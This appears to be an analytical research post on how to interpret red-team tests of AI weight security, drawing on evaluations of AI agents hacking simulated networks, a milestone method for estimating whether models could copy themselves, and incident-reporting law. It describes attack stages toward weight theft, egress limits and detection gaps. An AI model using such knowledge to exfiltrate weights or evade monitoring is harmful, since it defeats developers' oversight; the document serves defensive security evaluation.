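The red team's failure to break in is weak evidence that the developer is secure. mnemonic estimates that an advanced attacker has between six months and two years, compared with four to six weeks per scenario for a red team. Suppose an attacker would need six months on average to get a foothold, with the same chance of success every week. That attacker would fail in the first three weeks 89% of the time, but would get in within two years 98% of the time. So the red team could easily have failed for three weeks even if a patient attacker would almost certainly get in.

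If the control team had granted the foothold on the first day, the second row would read "untested" and the developer would get no credit for those three weeks. The red team would also have reached the weights three weeks sooner and, at the permitted rate, moved out 9.6 gigabytes instead of 3.8. But the verdict under RAND's rule for layers would be the same.

The marks leave room for argument, since "aided" covers everything from a hint to a working account. After one test, mnemonic found that its red team could have assembled most of the information in a leg-up by itself. A reviewer might reasonably treat that stage as almost unaided. But the red team has an interest in calling the help trivial, and the developer in calling it decisive. In European tests, a test manager approves each leg-up. A developer that tests itself voluntarily would need to find an outsider to do this, ideally one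 who also agrees on the marks during the test.

### "We would have caught you here"

Defenders often dispute a result by pointing to a stage where they noticed something. They argue that if they would have removed the intruder at that point, the red team's later steps are irrelevant.

In *Measuring the Success of Your Adversary Simulations*, Lang (2025), who works for the red-teaming company TrustedSec, says that one detection does not invalidate the rest of an attack, and that ideally the defenders would detect the red team at several points along the chain. Lang also thinks that whether the red team reached its objectives is a poor measure of a test's usefulness if the team tries everything and the defences hold, or if it succeeds but the defenders learn nothing.

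The arithmetic supports Lang's view of detection. Suppose the developer's staff would notice stolen credentials 70% of the time, which is a good rate. Three intruders in ten would still get past. If the staff also had an even chance of noticing an intruder at each of the next three stages, fewer than 4% of intruders would get through unseen. A developer that ended the test at the first detection would not learn whether the chances at those later stages were even or close to zero.

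But the defenders have a point, because the later stages prove less when the red team had help reaching them. When staff unmistakably detect a red team, the ECB has the control team propose a way to continue, which the test manager must approve. If this means leaving a compromised account open, the control team has helped the red team, just as it would by giving it a password. The record should list that help for every later stage. In the twelve-week test, if staff had tried to disable the stolen employee account and the control team had kept it open, the last stages would have depended on both that help and the foothold the red team was given. They would still be evidence about the defences near the weights, but weaker evidence that a thief would have got that far.

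The defenders also have to show that they would have caught the red team. The ECB's framework requires them to list the actions they detected at each step, with the matching log entries. An entry shows that a system recorded the event, but not that anyone would have acted on it in time. Lang recommends measuring how long the defenders take to detect an attack and how long they take to respond. If an alert about the credentials appeared on a Monday but nobody opened it until the following week, and the red team could read the weights by Thursday, the defenders would not have caught a real thief in time.

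The claim is hardest to judge at the egress limit, where a full copy would take 20 years. The developer's staff could plausibly say that they would have noticed at some point in that time. But if they had a 1% chance of detecting the transfer each day, they would have only a 13% chance of noticing one that lasts two weeks, so their failure to notice this one doesn't support or refute the claim. To test it, the control team could run many short transfers of harmless data on unannounced days and count how many the staff detect.

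## Whether progress through the early stages predicts theft

The red team in the twelve-week test completed five of the seven stages by itself and received a sixth, the foothold, from the control team. How close it came to theft depends on how hard the last stage would have been. A developer that puts most of its protection near the weights should expect red teams to complete most of the stages and then stop, so this result isn't necessarily a bad sign.

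### Equal risks, different averages

Leave out reconnaissance, which almost anyone can complete, and the fictional attack has six stages, from the foothold to a copy outside. If *p*₁ to *p*₆ are the chances of completing each stage from the one before, the chance of theft is their product, and the average progress is:

Average stages completed = *p*₁ + *p*₁*p*₂ + … + *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄*p*₅*p*₆

The kth term in the sum is the chance that the red team completes at least k stages. The table gives both figures for three developers.

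| Defences | Chance at each of the first five stages | Chance at the last stage | Chance of theft | Average stages completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even | 80% | 80% | 26% | 2.95 |
| Weak, with a moderate last stage | 99% | 27.6% | 26% | 5.11 |
| Weak, with a strong last stage | 99% | 1% | 1% | 4.86 |

The developer with even defences and the one with a moderate last stage are equally likely to lose their weights, but red teams get much further against the second. The developer with a strong last stage is by far the safest of the three, yet its average still looks much worse than 2.95. Giving later stages more points would fix this only if the points matched the chances in the table, and nobody knows those chances in advance.

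Stage records are better at showing where a developer's protection lies. Suppose three red teams in a row complete five stages and fail at the sixth. This would happen 33% of the time to the developer with a moderate last stage, but only about 0.03% of the time to the one with even defences, so the three records would be strong evidence that the last stage provides most of the protection. They would not show how strong that stage is, because the developer with a strong last stage would produce the same records 83% of the time.

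### Why counting thefts doesn't settle it

There are too few tests to avoid averages by counting only completed thefts. If the chance of theft in each test is *p*, the probability of no thefts in three independent tests is (1 − *p*)³, which is 5% when *p* is 63%. At the usual 95% confidence level, three tests without a theft therefore rule out only values of *p* above 63%. The developer with even defences would have no thefts in three tests 40% of the time.

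A test that ends in theft is much more informative than one that doesn't. One theft in three tests rules out a chance of theft below 1.7%, which is enough to refute a developer's claim to have kept the risk to 1%.

Real tests are also less independent than this assumes. A developer may hire the same company each year, and the company may try the same routes. The developer's network changes too, so three annual tests are single tests of three somewhat different networks. I don't see a way around this with human red teams. AI agents can repeat the same attack on an identical copy of a network, and the best evidence on early progress comes from them.

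### AI agents on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first model to finish it. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model and updated the results in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its latest results, from 1 December, are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

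| Published | Model | Range | Attempts finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
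| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In the April results, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. Most of that difference comes from the three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts that finished. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 completed steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. The average partly reflects how often a model finishes, so it adds less to the finishing rate than it seems to.

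Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. If every step were equally hard for it, that average would imply a 22% chance of finishing, or about two attempts in ten. It finished none. Bad luck alone would produce that result 9% of the time, so it is only weak evidence that the later steps were harder.

Ten attempts are also too few for fine comparisons. Two equally capable versions of a model would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time, so the rise from three to six could be chance. The result on Zero Energy is much clearer, because twelve successes in twelve attempts put the true rate above 78%, at 95% confidence.

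AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, has the best example of a misleading start. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, used slightly less computation on average than any other model to reach the seventh step of The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step and then stalled. A forecast based on the first seven steps would have put it among the leaders. AISI notes that you can't tell from the record of steps whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

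Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, shows a related problem. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment.

### What the ranges left out

None of these networks had people defending it. The ranges AISI used from April to July had no active defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy is harder. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and SpecterOps helped build it, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy's controls were automated, with no security team watching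 or responding.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI considers them to have started from an assumed breach. The result is therefore closer to the chance of success from a foothold than from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, which makes sense for measuring what a thief with an unrestricted model could do.

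Human defenders could change these results a great deal if they reacted quickly, because an alarm at an early step can end an attempt that would otherwise have finished. Constantin gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A security team that took a day to react would have been too late for most of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts.

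Tests of individual skills give another reason for caution about predicting theft from early stages. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 94% of isolated network-attack tasks and GPT-6 Astra at 100%. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. The tests are too different to compare directly, but a small gap in success at each step can become a large gap over a whole attack. An attacker with a 94% chance of success at each of 32 steps would complete them all only 14% of the time.

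Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, the skill of staying undetected, with the two models scoring 51% and 52%. Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so a model could solve it without being very good at evasion. GPT-6 Astra made no successful attack on Irregular's fully hardened targets.

### Early success as a sign of skill

The calculations so far use a fixed chance of success at each stage, but attackers differ in skill. Early success is evidence that an attacker is skilled, so it can predict later success.

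Suppose half of all red teams are strong, with a 90% chance of completing each of six stages, and half are weak, with a 50% chance. Before the test, a randomly chosen team would have a 43% chance of completing any three consecutive stages it attempted. If the team then completes the first three, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to 85%, and its chance of completing the remaining three is 64%.

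Progress through the early stages predicts theft only if the later stages need the same kind of skill. If the last stage is a hardware limit that stops strong and weak teams alike 99% of the time, any team that reaches it has a 1% chance of getting past it, however well it did earlier. Evaluators may also mistake the red team's skill for the developer's weakness. A score may get worse from one year to the next only because the developer hired a better red team.

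*AGENTCYBERRANGE*, a June benchmark by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), offers some evidence that skill in one part of an attack carries over to another. It scored two parts separately. In the web part, AI agents looked for the 110 flaws in 15 public-facing applications. In the internal part, the agents started at an entry point and tried to take over machines in eight simulated company networks. A marker on each machine showed whether they had gained ordinary or full control of it. The table gives the average success rates over three attempts, without hints.

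| Model | Web flaws exploited | Internal tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8% | 12% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 11% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3% | 6% |

Apart from one tie, the models come in the same order in both columns, so those that were better at getting in were also better once inside. The size of the lead didn't carry over. GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on the web part and twice as good on the internal part. (Liu and colleagues left out 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 stopped for safety reasons.)

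Multiplying the columns would not give the chance of complete success, because the web figure is the share of all the flaws that a model exploited, and an intruder may need only one. Over its three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited flaws in 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw gives control of a machine, but GPT-5.5's chance of getting in somewhere was surely much higher than 16%.

The internal part also shows that two attackers can complete the same stage and end up in different positions. In one network, agents got credit for taking over the company's internal wiki server, even though they didn't search the wiki thoroughly for the credentials that would have let them go further. A red-team test's score can have the same fault if it records only that the team reached the research cluster and not what the team could do from there.

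Unlike AISI's ranges, some of these networks had a defender, although it was another AI agent, which reacted to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. Liu and colleagues found that the attacking agents often set off decoys and left warning signs. Results also varied a lot between attempts by the same model, so a single attempt at any of these networks would have been a poor guide to the model's performance.

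### Google DeepMind's milestone method

If complete successes are too rare to count, evaluators might be able to test each stage separately and multiply the results. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 to estimate whether AI models could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes and reanalyses their results.

Phuong and colleagues divided each task into milestones. For each milestone, they prepared a computer as though the model had completed all the earlier ones, and ran the model ten times from there. They combined the results into an upper limit on the chance that the model could complete the whole task. On one task with four milestones, two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, they concluded that its chance of completing the task was below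 1 in 2,700, with 97.5% probability.

The method is attractive because reaching the same limit directly would take about 10,000 complete attempts, all unsuccessful. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from the method's assumptions. Phuong and colleagues treated the chances of passing the milestones as unrelated, and assumed that each chance was equally likely, before testing, to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each milestone therefore starts with an average chance of 50%, so dividing the same task into more milestones makes it look safer. Before any testing, the task has a 6% chance of success with four milestones and a 0.4% chance with eight.

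The failures may also share a cause. If poor instructions caused the model to fail at the first milestone, they probably caused it to fail at the others too. The 40 failures would then be much weaker evidence than the calculation indicates. A red-team test has the same weakness if one inexperienced team attempts every stage.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a later finding, by Højmark and colleagues in 2024, that the method tends to underestimate the chance of success. The main reason is that the milestones cover only one route, and an attacker may succeed by another. Suppose the planned route to the weights has four milestones, each with a 50% chance, so that the estimate is 6%. If there is also a 20% chance that the attacker finds a stray copy of the weights and skips all four, the true chance is 25%.

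The prepared starting points also cause errors, which can make a red team's results too low or too high. A team that is given an account on the research cluster misses what it would have learned by breaking in, so it may do worse than a team that broke in. It may also do better, because the account may be more reliable than a stolen one and no earlier alarm has alerted the defenders. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* warns that results from prepared states may not represent the states an agent reaches by itself.

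An upper limit on the chance that one attempt succeeds doesn't apply to a campaign of many attempts. An attacker with a 1 in 2,700 chance each time would succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts about 31% of the time. Repeated attempts were less of a concern when each one needed a team of people.

The method is most reliable where the stages can happen in only one order. An attacker must be able to read the weights before sending them out, so a test that begins with read access starts at a point every such attack must reach. The method is least reliable for the stages between the foothold and the weights, where a real company has many paths.

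### A human team that ran out of time

People who argue about partial progress often have in mind a red team that stopped just short of its target. CISA (2023), the American government's cybersecurity agency, described one in detail. Its red team spent three months in 2022 attacking a large critical infrastructure organisation, at that organisation's request, to try to reach certain sensitive business systems.

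The team broke in, spread across several sites and gained full control of three workstations next to two of those systems, but reached neither system. At one, a two-factor authentication prompt blocked the team's login, and time ran out before the team could try a way around it. At the other, time ran out before the team could carry out a plan that CISA considered viable.

A stage score would treat the two systems alike, since the team stopped one stage short in both, but the evidence about them is quite different. In one, the second proof of identity stopped a real attempt, so there is some reason to think it works. In the other, the last stage was untested, and the team might well have reached it with another month.

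The deadline can greatly affect how many stages a team completes. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack has six stages, that each takes two weeks on average with the same chance of completion every day, and that no defence stops the team for good. The team would complete all six stages within 12 weeks 55% of the time, and within 24 weeks 98% of the time. About one test in six would end after 12 weeks with exactly five stages complete. A team facing a last defence that it could never beat might also complete five, so readers need to know why the team stopped and how long it had been trying.

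This problem also affects tests of AI agents. AISI limited how much text the model could process and produce in each attempt, and found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. Some of its seven unfinished attempts might have finished with a higher limit.

In CISA's test, the early stages were probably a good guide to what a patient attacker could do, because the defenders never interrupted the red team. The organisation had a mature security programme but never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response. An attacker with another three months could have kept going from the same workstations. If the staff had found and removed the team in the second month, its progress up to then would have been a much weaker guide to the chance of reaching the target.

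### Access that outlasts the attempt

An unsuccessful attack can also make the next one easier. In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave hacking challenges to two AI models. One model used progress that the other had made earlier, which saved time and money. They call this a "piggy-back attack" and warn that it could happen on real systems where the owner has fixed only some of the flaws or hasn't fully cleaned up after an incident.

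This observation comes from practice challenges and doesn't establish how often this happens. But it undermines the assumption that each attempt starts from nothing. Suppose three attackers target a developer one after another, and each can start afresh or continue where the last one stopped.

| Defences | Chance of theft, fresh starts | Chance of theft, inherited progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Even (80% at each of six stages) | 60% | 80% |
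| Weak, with a moderate last stage (99%, then 27.6%) | 60% | 61% |

Inherited access helps a great deal when the difficulty is spread across the stages, because each attacker can skip work the others have done. It hardly helps when nearly all the difficulty is at the end, since any attacker would have got that far anyway. So the developer with evenly difficult defences has more reason to worry about the progress its red teams make, even though they make less of it on average.

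The calculation assumes that the developer undoes none of an attacker's progress between attacks. If the developer finds the intruder, closes the route and disables the stolen accounts, the next attacker has to start from the beginning. Cleanup also matters after a red-team test. If nobody deletes the copy of the weights that the red team staged in the twelve-week test, a later intruder could find it without defeating access control.

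### Which stages are worth watching

Reaching a stage helps predict theft if every likely route passes through it and attackers often fail there. Few stages meet both conditions. Gaining a foothold matters only for outsiders. Many routes, but not all, pass through employee credentials and the research cluster, and an attacker may have a dozen ways to get past them. But nobody can copy the weights without read access. An attacker who has read access can usually stage a copy easily, so reaching that stage adds little to an estimate of the chance of theft.

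For the fictional developer, the chance of theft from a foothold is the chance of staging a copy, multiplied by the chance of getting that copy out. The red team staged a copy in its only attempt, so the chance of staging one is above 5%, at 95% confidence, and could be close to 100%. The chance of getting the copy out could be almost anything, because the red team never tried to get around the egress limit. If another red team reached the weights by the same route, its result would narrow the range for staging a copy but not for getting it out.

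The developer would learn more from several attempts on the egress limit, each starting with full access to the weights. As with attempts from a foothold, ten independent failures would bring the upper limit on the chance of success down to 26%. To be close to independent, the attempts should use different people and approaches, and the usual security staff should be on duty without knowing the dates.

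## Whether harm is done before any weights leave

The fictional developer could use repeated attempts on the egress limit to estimate how likely a theft is, but not to learn what an intruder could do without taking the weights. An intruder who reached the research cluster could read research documents, query the model, or set up a way to get back in later. All of these do some harm, but not all are failures to protect the weights.

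### Research secrets

A model's architecture specifies its parts, their sizes and how they connect. RAND observes that the architecture is far smaller than the weights and harder to protect. The same is true of the developer's training methods.

Suppose the fictional developer's architecture, training code and research notes total 10 megabytes. An intruder could send them out in 53 minutes under the egress limit, while the full weights would take 20 years. The limit might not apply to these files, because researchers need them on their own laptops, outside the system that holds the weights. The red team may therefore have been able to read them at the third stage, when it obtained an employee's credentials, or at the fourth, when it reached the research cluster.

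A thief who has the secrets but not the weights still has to train a model before using it. The secrets are therefore worth little to a criminal gang, but they could save months of research for a foreign state or a rival company with enough hardware. Anyone who steals the weights later will also need the architecture to run them. The developer can't take back stolen secrets any more than it can take back stolen weights.

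Anthropic (2026) treats algorithmic secrets as a separate target from weights in its *Advanced AI Framework*, the longer document behind the June recommendations described earlier. The framework would require developers to test their defences for both, but its definition of an incident they must report includes the theft of weights and not the theft of secrets.

### Using the model in place

An intruder can also run the model on the developer's machines and take only the answers. The 3.8 gigabytes of weights that the red team moved out were probably useless to a thief, but the same amount of data could hold more than a million pages of the model's answers, at about 3 kilobytes a page. The egress limit does very little to prevent this misuse, because it is designed to let answers out while keeping the weights in.

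The intruder might also find a more dangerous model than the one customers use. Developers sometimes keep versions with few safeguards for testing, and under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, they should give evaluators access to such a version where appropriate. An intruder who could use one would have much of what a thief of the weights wants for as long as the access lasted.

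The main difference from theft is that the developer can end the intruder's access by closing the account. The developer may also have a log of every question the intruder asked. The intruder can't give copies of the model to other people or run it on more machines. But the developer no longer controls answers the intruder has already received, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation of the model, which is called distillation.

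### An incident without theft

Outsiders have used a restricted model in this way. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (April 2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic was offering the model to only a limited number of companies because it considered the model powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release.

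SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026), which reported two days after the first story that the group still had access. The group had used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. (This may be the incident with the contractors' API key mentioned earlier, although the early reports gave different details.)

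Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access" to its Mythos model through a vendor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Anthropic thus classed the event as unauthorised access, not as a loss of weights. That fits the reported facts, since a person can use a model without being able to read its weight files.

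Under the theft-only view, this was not a failure. Under RAND's rule, it was a failure only if the group defeated a defence that Anthropic had declared as a layer around the weights. But Anthropic had also promised, in effect, to control who could use the model, and that control failed on the first day. The harm seems to have been small only because of how the group chose to use its access.

### Which duty has failed

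| What the intruder does | Earliest stage in the twelve-week test | What the developer can undo | What has failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps a way back in | 2 | All of it, if it finds the intruder | Detection and cleanup |
| Reads research secrets | 3 or 4 | Nothing | Protection of secrets |
| Uses the model in place | 4 | Future use, but not past answers | Control over who uses the model |
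| Reads the weights or copies them inside the network | 5 or 6 | All of it, if it closes the access and deletes the copies | Protection of the weights |

The last row is a failure of weight protection under RAND's rule, but not under the theft-only view. The other rows can also become failures of weight protection. If an intruder keeps an account that can read the weights, the developer has failed at both cleanup and weight protection, because the intruder can get back in and still has access to the files. An intruder might also alter the weights, which is a separate harm and needs its own test.

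The stage numbers are the earliest plausible ones. If the red team obtained the credentials of an employee who designed models, it could have had the company's most valuable secrets at the third stage, but a sales employee's account might not give access to any research documents.

### What the law counts as an incident

Legislators have had to decide which of these events a developer must report, and they have drawn the line in different places.

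California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces as enacted, covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of the weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

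The definition therefore requires injury but not exfiltration. If a thief took a complete copy of a model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. Someone might use the copy to hurt people a year later, but by then the developer might not know that its model was involved. The law sets a faster deadline of 24 hours for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That doesn't help much with stolen weights, because a theft does not become a critical safety incident until somebody has been hurt.

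Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack in which a stolen model did that much damage without meaningful human oversight would probably count, even if nobody was injured. But the damage would again come long after the theft.

New York's law has the same injury condition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe so. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

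New York's legislature first passed a much broader definition in June 2025. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists events that would have counted without any injury, so long as they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One was unauthorised access to the weights, which would have covered an intruder at stage five. Another was unauthorised use of a model, which might have covered the Mythos incident. A third was the critical failure of a technical control, which comes close to RAND's rule that the defeat of one layer is a failure. The governor then negotiated an amendment with the legislature, and the amended text uses California's definition almost word for word.

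The European Union asks for reports much earlier. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by another method. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models.

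The code's security provisions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require providers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. Under this definition, an intruder who reads the weights has exfiltrated them, even if no data leaves the network. The code doesn't define "associated assets", but the phrase could cover the architecture and the software that runs the model.

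A provider could still dispute a case of mere access, because the breach has to be serious. The code gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A provider might therefore argue that an intruder who only looked at the files caused no such harm. The code's specific deadline for exfiltration is a good reason to reject that argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

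Anthropic's framework takes a middle position. It would require a report within 15 days of weights being exfiltrated or deliberately and maliciously modified, whether or not anyone was hurt, but not when they were only accessed. Anthropic noted when it released the framework that it had supported both state laws, so it is asking for more than the laws it helped to pass.

The last column of the table shows when the red team's actions in the twelve-week test would first have triggered a report if a real intruder had taken them.

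| Text | What must happen to the weights | Is injury needed? | Deadline | First reportable stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Access, modification or exfiltration | Yes | 15 days | 5, but only if someone is hurt |
| RAISE Act | Access, modification or exfiltration | Yes | 72 hours | 5, but only if someone is hurt |
| EU code | Access or transfer from secure storage | No | 5 days | 5 |
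| Anthropic's proposal | Exfiltration or malicious modification | No | 15 days | 7 |

Anthropic's proposal sets no minimum amount of data, so the first gigabyte to leave would arguably be enough, even though it would be useless to a thief.

A red team's success triggers none of these duties, because the developer has authorised the access. The result can still reach the regulator under the EU code, which requires providers to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including any available reports from independent security reviews. Providers must also update the model report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a red team could read the weights with an ordinary employee's credentials, that may well be such a reason. Anthropic's framework would have developers tell a government agency what categories of weakness a test found and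 whether they had fixed them.

### What developers promise to prevent

A developer can promise that nobody will steal the weights, that nobody will access them without permission, or that it will maintain certain controls. Published policies mix all three. In its December 2025 comparison of 12 developers' policies, METR found commitments on weight security in all but Naver's. METR describes the purpose of these commitments in one place as preventing theft and in another as preventing unauthorised access.

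If a red team read the weights but took nothing, that would break a promise to prevent access but not a promise to prevent theft. A promise to have certain controls in place could be kept even if all the weights were stolen, since the thief might have got past every control.

The OpenAI policy that METR quotes comes closest to promising controls. It requires "appropriate security controls" during development for models that reach its "High" capability threshold. The developer's policy quoted earlier is about theft, which it promises to make "extremely difficult for non-state actors". California's law is also about theft, at least where it deals with prevention. It requires large developers to publish their practices for securing unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". This requirement doesn't mention access, although the law's definition of an incident does.

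The EU code requires all three. Signatories must prevent both unauthorised access to unreleased weights and unauthorised copying of them, and the code lists a control for each objective. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, so going through the list isn't enough to meet the commitment. Each signatory must also state which attackers its defences should stop. These must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who start with no access and work for several months with up to €1 million. A commercial red team could match that effort, so an outsider could test whether the defences would stop such a group.

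The code exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one anybody can download. Stealing such a model would give the thief nothing new, which suggests that the drafters cared more about the consequences of losing the weights than about the loss itself.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to maintain a security programme "robust to external and insider threats" and "scaled to the consequences of compromise". If a red team managed to read the weights, that alone would not show that the developer had breached this duty. The programme would also have to cover the access that developers give to trusted partners, and outside parties with privileged access would need suitable protections of their own. These last two requirements are the most relevant to the Mythos incident, which would not have been reportable under the framework's definition of an incident.

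### Why the threshold for reporting can be lower

Under the theft-only view, a developer could pass a test even if the red team reached a stage at which a real intrusion would require a report under the EU code. The two standards can be consistent because filing a report has different consequences from failing a test.

Suppose a report takes $100,000 of staff time, and an early warning would avert $100 million of harm if the intruder was going to steal the weights. The report is worth making whenever the chance of theft is above 0.1%. If a failing verdict would avert the same harm but cost $20 million by delaying a product, it is worth giving only when the chance is above 20%. An event that leads to theft 5% of the time would therefore justify a report but not a failing verdict. These figures are invented, but the threshold for reporting will be lower as long as a report costs much less than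 a failing verdict.

Developers also have to decide whether to report before they know what happened. When a security team finds an intruder's account with read access to the weights, it may need weeks to find out whether the intruder took a copy. The EU code lets signatories file an incomplete first report and update it at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. According to the code, information about an incident may also be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it.

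An agency that hears only about thefts will also learn little. Suppose five developers each have a 20% chance a year that an intruder reaches their weights and a 2% chance of a theft. Over five years, the agency could expect five reports of access but has a 60% chance of receiving no report of theft. The agency might learn from reports of access that the same attacker had tried several companies, in time for the others to respond.

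The threshold can be too low, however. If every foothold counted, a developer with 2,000 laptops would file about two reports a year at the rate of compromise assumed earlier, and most would interest no one. Read access to the weights is a better threshold, because it should be rare and no one can steal the files without it.

Developers will report honestly only if a report doesn't count as a failure. A company that expected punishment for each report could interpret "access" narrowly, or monitor its systems less closely to discover less. The EU code accordingly describes a report as "not an admission of wrongdoing". California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California will publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027, but with the injury condition in place, readers may learn almost nothing from them about the security of weights.

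### One verdict or several

People who want a test to serve only one purpose argue that counting all these harms would make its result meaningless. Research secrets are in so many places that a competent red team will nearly always find some. Suppose a red team has a 90% chance of obtaining a valuable secret and, independently, a 5% chance of stealing the weights. If either counts as a failure, the developer fails 90.5% of the time. If it then made the most important improvement it could, by improving its defences until the chance of theft was only 1%, it would still fail 90.1% of the time.

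The objection also applies to how the developer responds. After a string of failures, its board could reasonably conclude that the tests are impossible to pass and start ignoring them. Or it might spend its security budget on protecting documents, because those account for most of the failures, even though a stolen model would do more damage.

This is a good argument against combining the harms in one verdict, but the developer can avoid the problem by asking for a separate verdict on each. It would then see the chance of theft fall from 5% to 1% in one set of results while the results for secrets stayed the same. The parties need a flag for each harm, agreed before the test. In the twelve-week test they could have used these:

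| Harm | Possible flag | Result of the twelve-week test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of the weights | A dummy file outside the network | Not captured within the egress limit; no attempt to get around it |
| Access to the weights | A marker file stored beside them | Would have been captured |
| Loss of research secrets | A fake design document on the research cluster | Unknown |
| Use of the model | The model's answer to an agreed, harmless question | Unknown |
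| A way back in | An account that still works a month after the cleanup | Unknown |

The three unknown results are a weakness of the test. The red team was on the research cluster and could probably have captured the flags for secrets and for use of the model with little extra effort. If it had, the developer would have learned that an intruder could do serious harm without approaching the egress limit. Checking for a way back in is more awkward, because someone has to return after the red team has left and the developer believes it has removed everything.

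Looking for extra flags, such as documents, leaves a red team less time to go after the weights. SpecterOps' advice to settle the primary objective first would limit the time lost. Separate verdicts also let a developer advertise the best one and omit the rest, as security companies have done with MITRE's results. An agency or customer that relies on the verdicts should ask to see all of them and ask which harms nobody tested.
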